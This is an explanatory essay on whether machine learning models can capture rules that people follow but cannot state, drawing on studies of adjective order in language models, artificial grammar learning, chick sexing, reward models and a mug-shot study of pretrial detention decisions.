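# Whether trained models can capture rules that humans cannot articulate, and what limits that capture

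## What it means to follow, state and capture a rule

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot put into words. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but almost nobody can explain how they do it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." He also held that all knowledge rests on some tacit knowledge, but the more modest claim is enough to raise a question about machines. If people follow rules they cannot state, can a machine learning model learn those rules from examples of what people do? And could it also learn regularities that no person has noticed?

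Here, a rule is any regularity that determines, or at least constrains, which output goes with which input, whether or not anyone has stated it. A speaker follows a rule when her choices conform to it, and she need not consult anything to do so. To articulate a rule is to state it in words or symbols well enough that someone else can apply it to new cases. "Take it off the heat when it smells right" is true, but it doesn't meet this standard because a novice can't cook from it.

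Programmers met the problem early, because an ordinary program does only what someone has spelled out. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, such as a physician's diagnosis, from a long list of if-then rules. They got the rules by interviewing specialists, but an expert would offer a textbook rule, depart from it on the next case and be unable to explain why. Engineers came to call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

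In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) stated the difficulty in general form and named it Polanyi's paradox. He argued that a programmer has to tell a computer every step of a task, and nobody can spell out steps that nobody explicitly understands. Tasks that people do by tacit knowledge are therefore hard to program, even when people find them easy. Autor's examples include cracking an egg over a mixing bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

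He saw two ways to automate such tasks anyway. Engineers can rearrange the surroundings so that the task no longer requires the tacit skill, as in a warehouse where robots carry whole shelves to human workers and never have to handle the goods. Or they can use machine learning, which he called an "end-run" around the paradox. If an engineer writes a program to recognise chairs by requiring legs, arms, a seat and a back, it will exclude many chairs, and if she loosens the requirements, it will admit tables. A learning program instead works out statistically, from a large set of pictures that people have labelled, which features go with the label "chair". It then uses the result to recognise chairs that were not in the set.

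### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. One of the small language models described below has 52 million parameters, and large ones have many billions. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, token, which may be only part of a word).

Training begins with more or less random parameters. The training program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and computes a penalty called the loss:

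loss = −log P(actual next word, given the words before it)

Suppose the text reads "a big red ball", and after "a big" the model gives "red" a probability of 2%. The loss on that word, using natural logarithms, is about 3.9. The program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. If the probability of "red" rises to 5%, the loss falls to about 3.0. The program repeats this across millions or billions of words. No one supplies the rule that size words come before colour words, so anything the model learns about their order comes from these adjustments.

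A low loss on the training cases may mean only that the parameters have stored them. Researchers therefore measure the model on test cases held back from training. These usually come from the training distribution, meaning the range of cases, with their frequencies, that the training examples were drawn from. Such a case can be new but ordinary, like a Wikipedia sentence with a pair of adjectives that never appeared together in training. Out-of-distribution cases are of kinds outside that distribution, such as sentences in an invented English that puts colour before size. Doing well on new but ordinary cases gives limited assurance that a model will do well on out-of-distribution ones, because many different rules can fit the same training data and still give different answers outside the training distribution.

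### Three ways for a rule to go unstated

From childhood, English speakers reliably say "big red ball" and reject "red big ball". Few can state the rule they are following, and many have never noticed that there is one.

Linguists have proposed rules for adjective order since the nineteenth century. According to *Investigating Cross-Linguistic Adjective Ordering Tendencies with a Latent-Variable Model* (2020), all the theories place adjectives on a scale but differ over what the scale measures. One family of theories sorts adjectives into classes with a rigid order, such as size before colour. Another, due to the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, puts words for inherent properties (colour, material, nationality) closest to the noun. A more recent proposal ranks adjectives by subjectivity, with the less subjective ones nearer the noun. For example, whether a ball is big is more a matter of opinion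 than whether it is red. *Predicting cross-linguistic adjective order with information gain* (2020) cites experiments in which subjectivity reliably predicts English preferences, and follow-up studies with similar results in Tagalog, Mandarin, Arabic and Spanish. Analysts can therefore state, at least roughly, a rule that speakers follow but cannot state themselves. Anyone who reads "size before colour" can apply it to a pair of adjectives they have never heard together.

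The usual rules for adjective order hold only roughly. A speaker who wants to stress a contrast will ask for "a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one", and people say things like "these wooden old chairs" even when they intend no contrast. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the best models that combine many proposed factors explain only about 71% of human preferences. Some of the remainder may be free variation, with no rule behind it. But where speakers agree with one another and the theories still get the case wrong, there is a regularity that nobody has yet stated.

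It is also possible that nobody will ever state the rule for adjective order in a form a person could use. The crudest statement would list the usual order for every pair of adjectives. The test sentences of Jumelet and colleagues contain 2,341 different adjectives, which makes about 2.7 million pairs, and the list would need further entries for contexts that reverse the order. If a much shorter statement does as well as the list, linguists haven't found it yet. If none does, the shortest accurate statement is too long for a person to learn or apply, even though nothing in it is mysterious. No one knows which of these is true. Linguists have failed for a century to find a compact and complete statement, which is some evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

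### Grades of capture

A model captures a rule when it learns the rule from examples. In a weak sense, it might only give the right output on the cases it was trained on. It might also give the right output on new cases, or compute the rule internally, using the quantities the rule mentions. Each kind of capture needs different evidence.

Familiar cases are the easiest to test. Jumelet and colleagues took 9,396 sentences in which a noun has two adjectives, swapped the adjectives, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two versions:

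preference = log P(original order) − log P(swapped order)

A positive number means the model favours the order the writer used. The test used Pythia, a family of openly released language models whose training text, the Pile, is open to inspection. The largest Pythia model favoured the writer's order 91.7% of the time when given the earlier part of the same sentence, and 88.1% of the time when given the phrase alone.

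A score of about 90% on this test shows that the model matches familiar cases, which is not enough to show that it has captured the rule. Choosing whichever order of the two adjectives is more common in the Pile, with no model involved, matches the writer's order 86.8% of the time, so a large enough look-up table would come close to the model's score. Only 39 of the 9,396 pairs had never occurred in the Pile. Subjectivity alone predicts the writer's order 69.3% of the time. None of these figures can be compared with the 71% above, which comes from a different test.

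Jumelet and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar adjective pairs by using snapshots that the developers had saved during training. At an early snapshot, many pairs had not yet appeared in either order, so a table of pair counts would have had no data on them. The models still favoured the writer's order on up to about 85% of these pairs. The figure fell later in training, probably because the pairs still unseen by then were more unusual. This is decent evidence that the models generalise from pairs they have seen to pairs they haven't.

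A stricter method is to delete the evidence before training starts. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, did this for a related rule, that English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" rather than "fluffy two dogs". They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote every noun phrase that combined a demonstrative ("this", "those"), a number or an adjective, so that each noun kept only one of them. The resulting text could contain "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but not "two fluffy dogs". Models of three sizes trained on this text still favoured the normal order in 76%, 73% and 70% of test phrases, from the smallest model to the largest, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions based on how strongly each modifier is associated with its noun agreed with the models only 52 to 54% of the time, so these associations did not explain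 the models' choices.

The filter treated a run of adjectives as a single block, so "big red ball" stayed in the training text, and the result is not direct evidence about the order of two adjectives. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also question whether success after any such filtering reflects real generalisation or leftover patterns among neighbouring words that keep accuracy modestly above chance. They point to an experiment with invented words in which models learned a grammatical pattern from direct examples but failed to extend it from indirect ones.

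The worry applies here to some extent. The models' strongest preference was for phrases like "those two dogs", at 94% in the two smaller models. The filter ignored articles, so phrases like "the two dogs" remained in the text. A model that treats "those" much like "the" would therefore get "those two dogs" right, and so handle an unfamiliar case correctly, without anything we would call a rule of scope. The models may have scored well for this simpler reason.

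Out-of-distribution cases are harder still. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tests for language models, includes a task that shuffles the standard English order of adjectives. The model receives 50 to 250 sentences that follow the new order and must identify which of ten further sentences are correct. The examples are in the prompt, so the model has to use them without any change to its parameters. Some of the models tested in 2025 correctly inferred parts of the new order but still chose their answers by ordinary English order. Newer models may well do better, but the failure shows that a well-learned pattern can continue to influence a model's output where the pattern no longer applies.

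Establishing the strongest grade of capture requires looking inside the model, which none of these tests does. A list of pairs and a subjectivity scale could give identical answers on every test anyone runs, even though only the scale uses subjectivity to compute them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies such questions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes it as reverse engineering a model's internal computations, partly by deleting or replacing parts of the model to find which ones a given computation depends on.

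In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) used one such technique, the interchange intervention, to study subject-verb agreement. They ran a model on two inputs, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed to match. By repeating this at every layer and every position in the sentence, they could locate the parts of the model that carried information about agreement.

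The same technique would suit adjective order. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model gives each adjective a place on a scale and favours sequences that run down it. The experimenter runs the model on "a big" and on "a red", then copies only the part of the internal state that supposedly holds the place on the scale from the "big" run into the "red" run. If the hypothesis is right, "round" should become more likely as the next word, since "big round" is normal and "red round" is not. The model's other information about "red" should stay the same, and the effect should hold for many other adjectives. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld leave looking inside their models to future work.

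To look for a quantity inside a model, an experimenter needs at least a candidate statement of the rule to tell her which quantity to look for. For rules that nobody has stated, which matter most to this question, she has no candidate, and asking the model for one brings problems of its own. Testing the model on unfamiliar cases is much less demanding, because it only requires someone who can judge whether the outputs are right. For adjective order, any fluent speaker can do that without being able to state the rule.

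## Rules people follow but cannot state

English speakers learn adjective order as children, unobserved, so nobody can say exactly which examples they learned it from. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by inventing grammars and teaching them to adults. Each grammar is a small set of rules about which letters may appear and which may follow which. One that he and his colleagues used several times has the letters M, R, T, V and X, and allows strings such as VXVT and MTTVRX.

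Participants study a list of strings that obey a grammar, usually without knowing that any rules exist. The experimenter then tells them there were rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they obey the grammar. Most people sort better than chance but can't say what the rules are. Reber concluded that they had absorbed the grammar unconsciously. Abrams and Reber (1988) describe the resulting knowledge as "abstract and rule-governed".

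### Rules or fragments

The scores in these experiments are modest. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, gave French psychology students 20 strings to study for ten minutes and then asked for 100 judgements, half of them on strings that broke the grammar. Students discouraged from looking for rules got 63.3% right, and those told to look for rules got 60.2%, so looking for them didn't help.

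Another group of students studied only a list of letter pairs, such as VX and TT, cut from the same strings. Because the pairs didn't show which letters may begin a string, Perruchet and Pacteau set aside the test strings that were wrong only in their first letter. On the rest, the students who had studied pairs scored 61.0% and those who had studied strings scored 59.3%. The pairs were enough to match the usual performance, even though nobody can learn the structure of a whole string from isolated pairs.

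In a further experiment, some illegal test strings contained a forbidden pair, while others, like VRX, contained only permitted pairs, one of which was in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau scored each student by the percentage of illegal strings she rejected minus the percentage of legal strings she rejected, so guessing gives zero. The average was 19.6 for strings with a forbidden pair and 7.0 for strings with a misplaced one, compared with about zero on both for students who had studied random strings. So the students learned a little about position, mostly about how strings begin.

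In 1977 Reber and Lewis had people rearrange scrambled letters into grammatical strings, and counted the letter pairs in their answers. The counts correlated at .72 with how common each pair is in the grammar as a whole, but at only .04 with how common it was in the strings people had studied. This seemed to support Reber's view that people had learned the grammar itself. Perruchet and Pacteau replied that the scrambled letters came from strings participants hadn't studied, which pushed them towards pairs missing from their study list. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* tested this with people who had studied only pairs, and found the same pattern of correlations. I think this means the anagram results don't show that people learned the grammar, although it doesn't prove that nobody learns more than fragments.

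In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet collected 16 experiments with untrained groups, whose scores ranged from 45% to 60%. A score of 60% on its own is therefore weak evidence of learning. The comparison with students who studied random strings is much stronger evidence.

This weakens the claim that people follow rules they can't state. The students clearly learned something from examples, but they couldn't state the experimenter's grammar largely because they hadn't learned it. They had learned a simpler rule, roughly "reject any string with an unfamiliar pair in it", and had some conscious access to its parts. When Perruchet and Pacteau asked students how sure they were that they had seen individual pairs, the students rated the old pairs 4.4 out of 6 and the new ones 3.3. A simulated student who used those ratings to reject strings did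 about as well as the real ones. *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) likewise found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how they classified whole ones.

### Chick sexing

Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch, so that they don't spend money feeding males, which will never lay eggs. Professional sexers can sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each one for less than a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. This makes them a favourite example of tacit knowledge.

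The psychologist Irving Biederman looked on and off for almost two decades at a published figure of male and female chicks' genitals without finding the difference. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar found it. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed with their sketch of the contrast.

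They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet that takes about a minute to read. Novices classified 18 pictures, read the sheet, and classified the same pictures again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Other novices, who took the test twice without the sheet, fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

Most of the pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and a sexer holding a live chick can squeeze the bump to see its shape better, so the test does not show that a minute of reading is better than decades of practice. Reading the sheet did make the novices' errors more like the professionals'. Before reading it, the novices' accuracy from picture to picture correlated at only .21 with the professionals'. Afterwards the correlation was .82, which is higher than the .57 between two random halves of the professionals.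 The professionals were probably relying on much the same cue as the novices who had read the sheet, at least for these pictures.

So for most chicks, the rule could be put into words, but the professionals had not done so. None of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results, and apparently nobody had needed to write the rule down.

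The rule on the sheet is only part of the skill. If the pictures are weighted by how often each type occurs, the instructed novices would get 89.8% right. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. The professionals reached that accuracy by spending years learning rare types, and one reported hearing that there are more than a thousand for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types would speed up the learning. It might, but a rule plus a large album of exceptions begins to resemble the list of adjective pairs.

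### Grammar in language models

English speakers accept "What did Anna read after cooking dinner?" and reject "What did Anna read a book after cooking?" Linguists attribute the difference to a restriction on which parts of a sentence a question word can come from. Most speakers follow this restriction without ever having heard of it.

In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, a test made of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contrasts an acceptable sentence with a minimally different unacceptable one. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, the same comparison Jumelet and colleagues made for adjectives. The best model in the original study, GPT-2, passed a little over 80% of the items. Individual people agreed with the intended answer about 89% of the time.

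The dispute over fragments arises here too, because Warstadt and colleagues found that a model that only counts sequences of up to five words passed about 61% of the tests. Knowing short fragments therefore gets a learner somewhat above chance, as it did for the French students, but GPT-2 did considerably better. It was reliable on agreement between subject and verb, but weaker on restrictions like the one above and on where words like "ever" can appear.

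Newer work has varied how much text models get. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence, and the best entries got about 85% of BLiMP right. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as a product of the amount of training text alone. MultiBLiMP, a 2025 extension with more than 125,000 pairs in 101 languages, found that models still had trouble with languages that have little text.

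Researchers generate BLiMP's sentence pairs from templates, and each template illustrates a rule that a linguist has already written down. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from text a rule that ordinary speakers follow but can't state, though not that it can learn rules that linguists haven't stated either.

Invented categories allow a tighter comparison between people and models. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), the learner sees sets of coloured shapes and has to work out which shapes count as, say, "wudsy". The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". After guessing for each set, the learner sees the right answers. Previously, the models that best explained people's behaviour on this task had built-in logical operations, such as "and", "or" and "not".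 Across four experiments, large language models, which lack these built-in operations, fitted people's behaviour at least as well.

But the two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules a learner would infer. A close fit to people's answers therefore doesn't show which rule they use, a problem that also arose in the dispute over Reber's letter strings.

### Preferences

Many people can tell which of two answers is better without being able to say what makes an answer good. Engineers exploit this with a reward model, which is a neural network that takes an output and returns a single number, its score. To train one, they show people two outputs, A and B, and record which they prefer. They then turn the scores into a probability with a formula that statisticians had long used to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

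P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The loss, computed as for a language model, is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training lowers this loss over thousands of comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so nobody has to say how good an output is, or why.

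In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A formula for a good backflip is hard to write in terms of joint angles and velocities, but anyone can look at two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. About 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to train a reward model, and the robot learned to flip by maximizing the model's scores. A robot trained with a reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand also flipped, but less gracefully.

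While training InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had only memorised the taste of the people who labelled the data. The models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned was shared between people. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had already captured most of the agreement there was to find.

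Inverse Constitutional AI, a method Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to turn people's choices back into stated rules. A language model looks at pairs of outputs and proposes principles that would explain why people chose as they did, such as "prefer the more concise answer". The program merges duplicates, checks how well each remaining principle predicts the recorded choices, and keeps a short list of the best. The final check is whether a language model given only that list can reproduce the choices, which is close to the standard for articulation set out earlier.

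In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Rajiv Movva and colleagues broke model outputs down into human-readable features and tested which ones predicted people's choices. Across seven preference datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an opaque model could predict. The features varied by dataset. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the paid annotators behind two of the other datasets disliked them. Users of a public site for comparing chatbots tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. I doubt many of those users would have given this as their rule if asked.

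### Whom judges send to jail

In American pretrial hearings, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, collected records of arrests made in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020. They trained a neural network on about 22,700 cases to predict, from the mug shot alone, whether the judge would detain the defendant. They do not claim that a face reveals who will commit a crime.

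Given only the faces of one detained and one released defendant picked at random, the network assigned the detained one a higher probability of detention 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also had the charge, prior record, age and gender reached 78.0%. Judges detained the quarter of defendants whose faces the network rated most likely to be detained 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. The gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

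Ludwig and Mullainathan showed volunteers pairs of mug shots, paid them for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had jailed, and told them the answer after each pair. The volunteers were right 51.4% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to the network's 62.5%, because the two people in each pair had the same gender and race and were close in age, which removed some of the easiest clues. A fairer comparison uses a regression that combines the network's prediction with the human guesses, demographic features, and facial traits from earlier psychology research, such as looking trustworthy or dominant. Including these other variables reduced the weight on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62, so the network had found something beyond what people could see or psychologists had already named. The signal was still weak, explaining about 3% of the variation in judges' decisions,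 compared with under 2% for all the known features together.

To find out what the signal was, Ludwig and Mullainathan used another network to generate artificial mug shots, then gradually altered each one to raise or lower its predicted chance of detention while changing the face as little as possible otherwise. In one example the prediction rose from 13% to 41%. Volunteers who were shown pairs of these faces began near chance, but after 30 pairs they could pick the one with the higher prediction 67% of the time. When asked what the difference was, nearly 40% of them mentioned, in some form, how well-groomed the person looked.

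Ludwig and Mullainathan then had other people rate the real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. They repeated the procedure with faces matched on grooming, and volunteers named a different feature, a wide or heavy face. Judges released defendants more often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who deal with these decisions in their work, had not recognised either pattern.

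Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a model learning a regularity in people's behaviour that nobody had described, but it has two weaknesses. First, the judge hears the lawyers and knows what is in the police report, while the network has access to neither, so grooming may partly be a proxy for something else the judge responds to. In an experiment with randomly altered faces, volunteers playing the judge were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This suggests that the features themselves have an effect, but the volunteers weren't judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have shown causation. Second, the named features explain only part of the network's predictions. Grooming, together with all the previously known features and the human guesses, accounts for about 24% of the variation in them. Some of the rest is error, and some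 is presumably part of the rule that nobody has put into words.

### Knowledge that lives in a practice

All of these cases concern tacit knowledge that an individual's behaviour reveals. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks they leave out the most important kind. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he says some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has made the effort to spell it out, which fits the chick sexers well. Other knowledge is tacit because of how bodies work. Few cyclists can explain how they balance, but a scientist could. The third kind, which he calls collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a society. Balancing on a bicycle is the same everywhere, but riding in traffic depends on what drivers and cyclists in that city currently expect of each other. People acquire such knowledge by taking part, and they keep adjusting as the practice changes.

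On this view, a model trained on records of behaviour gets at best a snapshot of a social practice. I think the objection is right that the model will miss later changes, but it underestimates how much the snapshot can capture, because social practice leaves very detailed traces in what individuals write and choose. Language is one of Collins's main examples of collective knowledge, and language models have learned a good deal of it from text alone, without taking part in any social practice during training.

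But practices change. In the Mecklenburg data, judges detained about 23% of defendants for most of the period but only 15% in the last six months, so a model that had learned the old rate would have predicted far too many detentions. Ludwig and Mullainathan had set those months aside with other unused cases until the journal accepted their article. Their main findings about appearance held up on the set-aside data as a whole, so in this case, at least, the overall rate went out of date faster than those findings did.

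### Learning what people could have said

In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues against training systems on examples for tasks whose rules people can already state. He accepts that learning from examples was the right approach to tasks like recognising faces, where people have no theory to offer. But companies now turn their written procedures into data so that a system can relearn them, and researchers have trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple and known. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the manual and insists on learning everything by watching colleagues. He argues that the approach is wasteful and produces systems that people can't correct by telling them something, and whose reasoning they can't follow.

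Part of this argument is out of date, because anyone can now type a rule into a language model's prompt and the model will often follow it. A well-learned habit can still override the rule, as it did in the test with shuffled adjective order. Kambhampati also partly concedes an objection when he says that the stubborn employee might discover how the company really works, since manuals are often wrong about that. For example, detention legally depends on risk, and nobody would have learned from the law that grooming predicts detention.

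Yet the same example shows why his complaint still matters. If a county trained a system on its judges' past decisions to advise future judges, the system could pick up the unstated rule about appearance and recommend jail more often for people who look unkempt. The county would want the system to follow the written rule, but the better it captured what judges actually do, the further it could stray from that rule.

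## The argument that a model can hold only the rules in its data

A system trained on judges' past decisions can pick up a rule about grooming because the judges were already following one, whether or not they knew it. It is less clear that a model could learn a rule that nobody behind its data was following. Many people think it couldn't, and their reasoning usually comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

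1. Training rewards a model for matching the distribution of its data, meaning how often each output turns up in each context.
2. The best possible match is the process that generated the data.
3. So a model can't learn any rule that is absent from that process.

If this argument is right, a language model can at best reproduce what the writers of its training text do, though it might still reveal habits they hadn't noticed.

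### Versions of the argument

The oldest version of this argument comes from Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes her remark that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. Lovelace had in mind programs that someone writes out step by step. Nobody orders a language model to put size words before colour words, but her objection still applies if the training examples count as orders.

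*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known modern version of the argument. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using statistics about how the forms combine and no reference to meaning. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the patterns come from the training data and that the system reproduces them in use. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a later post about the phrase, she describes such models as tracking which bits of words tend to occur together in their input. Her main concern is that readers of fluent English supply the meaning themselves and then credit the computer with it. This doesn't commit her to the whole argument, since someone could agree with her about meaning and still think that a model learns rules its sources don't follow.

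François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, gives a more detailed version in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data and then frozen. He calls it an "interpolative database" because it can only retrieve or blend what it has stored, which includes small programs as well as facts. If asked to explain in the style of a pirate how to sort a list in Python, a language model retrieves the explanation and a program for pirate style, then applies the program to the explanation. The answer may be new even though both parts come from the training data. But if a problem has no direct equivalent in that data, Chollet says, the model cannot solve it.

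In one of his examples, people asked ChatGPT in its first months which is heavier, ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers. It answered that they weigh the same. A trick question comparing one kilo of each is common on the web, and the model repeated the answer to that question.

Some of Chollet's other evidence is out of date. He prints a visual puzzle that he says no current model can solve, but models such as OpenAI's o3 have since scored highly on ARC, his original collection of such puzzles. He could answer that developers have trained their models on similar puzzles, so the database now contains an equivalent. He may be right, but unless he says in advance how similar two problems must be to count as equivalent, he can explain any success this way, which makes his claim very hard to test.

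### The mathematics behind it

The loss described earlier is a penalty on one word. Training pushes down its average, which for whole texts is

expected loss = E[−log P(X)], with X drawn from Q

Q is the true distribution, which gives the probability that the generating process produces each possible text. X is one such text, P(X) is the probability the model gives it, and E stands for the average over everything the process might produce. The average splits into two parts:

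expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable the process is and does not depend on the model. D(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest when the model matches Q.

Suppose writers choose "big red" 90% of the time and "red big" the other 10%. With logarithms to base 2, which give the loss in bits, a model that assigns the same 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.47. A model that assigns 50% to each has a loss of 1. A model that assigns 99% to "big red" follows the usual order more consistently than the writers do, and its loss is 0.68, which is worse than that of the model that copies their lapses. (People can still get better outputs than the sources produced by changing how they choose among a model's outputs.)

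So the first premise is true of this kind of training, although developers usually go on to train a model with rewards for outputs that people prefer, however rare those outputs were in the data. The second premise needs more care, because the formula shows that the best P is the distribution Q, and a distribution isn't a process. One program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Their outputs are identical, but the second uses a rule that the first doesn't. A model could likewise match Q perfectly by steps that the generating process never takes. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor are confusing levels, because at the level where that description fits, a human is also a predictor, of what the senses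 will deliver next.

The other piece of mathematics that people cite is the data processing inequality:

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

W is some fact about the world, X is the data, and Y is anything computed from the data without further information about W. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports how it landed. The report removes 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty about the coin. A listener can translate the report, summarise it or train a network on it, but the result will never remove more than 0.53 bits. The parameters of a trained model are an example of Y, because the training program computes them from the data and some random numbers unrelated to the coin.

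### Stated, followed or implied

The inequality is a theorem, so the dispute is about what follows from it. The answer depends on what it means for a rule to be "in" the data.

A rule could be "in the data" in the sense that the data states it, as a grammar book states that words for size come before words for colour. In that sense, the conclusion is plainly false. The mug-shot network was trained only on photographs and decisions, yet it learned a rule about grooming that nobody had written down. Language models are weaker evidence, because their training text may include grammar books.

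The sources might follow the rule without stating it. Most of the cases so far are like this, including adjective order, the judges' decisions and the tastes of people who compare two outputs. The argument is much more plausible here, since it's natural to think a model trained to imitate people will learn only what they do.

Finally, the data might imply the rule, meaning that someone with unlimited time to calculate could work it out from the data, or at least find it more probable. The data processing inequality concerns only this last sense. It does not account for how difficult a calculation is, so anything that follows from the data counts as already in the data. In this sense, Euclid's axioms contain all the theorems of his geometry, and a mathematician who takes ten years to prove one of them adds no information.

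Turing saw this problem in 1950. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that people who think machines can't surprise us falsely assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. If a model can derive consequences that its sources never derived, it may learn something new to everyone without violating the inequality.

Some researchers go further and claim that processing can create usable information. Decrypting a message, for instance, makes it far more useful. In a blog post, Nottingham replies that the extra information comes from the choice of processing. Someone who decrypts a message by trying every key needs to know what the language looks like to recognise the right result. Nottingham says she isn't trained in the field, but her reasoning seems right. What a model learns depends on both its data and its learning method, which favours some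 rules over others that fit the data equally well. Her objection matters less when the processing is a very short program, because such a program can contain little information.

So the case to test is a rule that the data imply but that the sources neither state nor follow.

### The author and the reader

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that models learn such rules because predicting is often harder than generating. They borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent clues that point to him. To predict the name just before the detective announces it, a reader has to reason from the clues back to the murderer. The author never had to do this, but a model trained to predict the name lowers its loss by learning to do it.

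Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, had made the same point with arithmetic. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "3233, 53, 61". The person who wrote the page could pick 53 and 61 and multiply them. A model that processes the page from left to right gets 3233 first, and can only predict what follows by factoring it. Yudkowsky argues that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of whatever it predicts. Commenters pointed out that rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it, and Yudkowsky accepts that language models won't factor large numbers. But one case where a model does acquire such an ability is enough for the argument.

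Finzi and colleagues built some with cellular automata. A cellular automaton of the simplest type is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all change together at every step. The new value of a cell depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight answers define the whole rule, and reading those answers as a binary number gives the rule its name. Rule 30 is 00011110:

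| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The generating program picks a random row, runs the rule, and then erases the first h cells of the starting row. The model receives the remaining cells and has to predict the final row.

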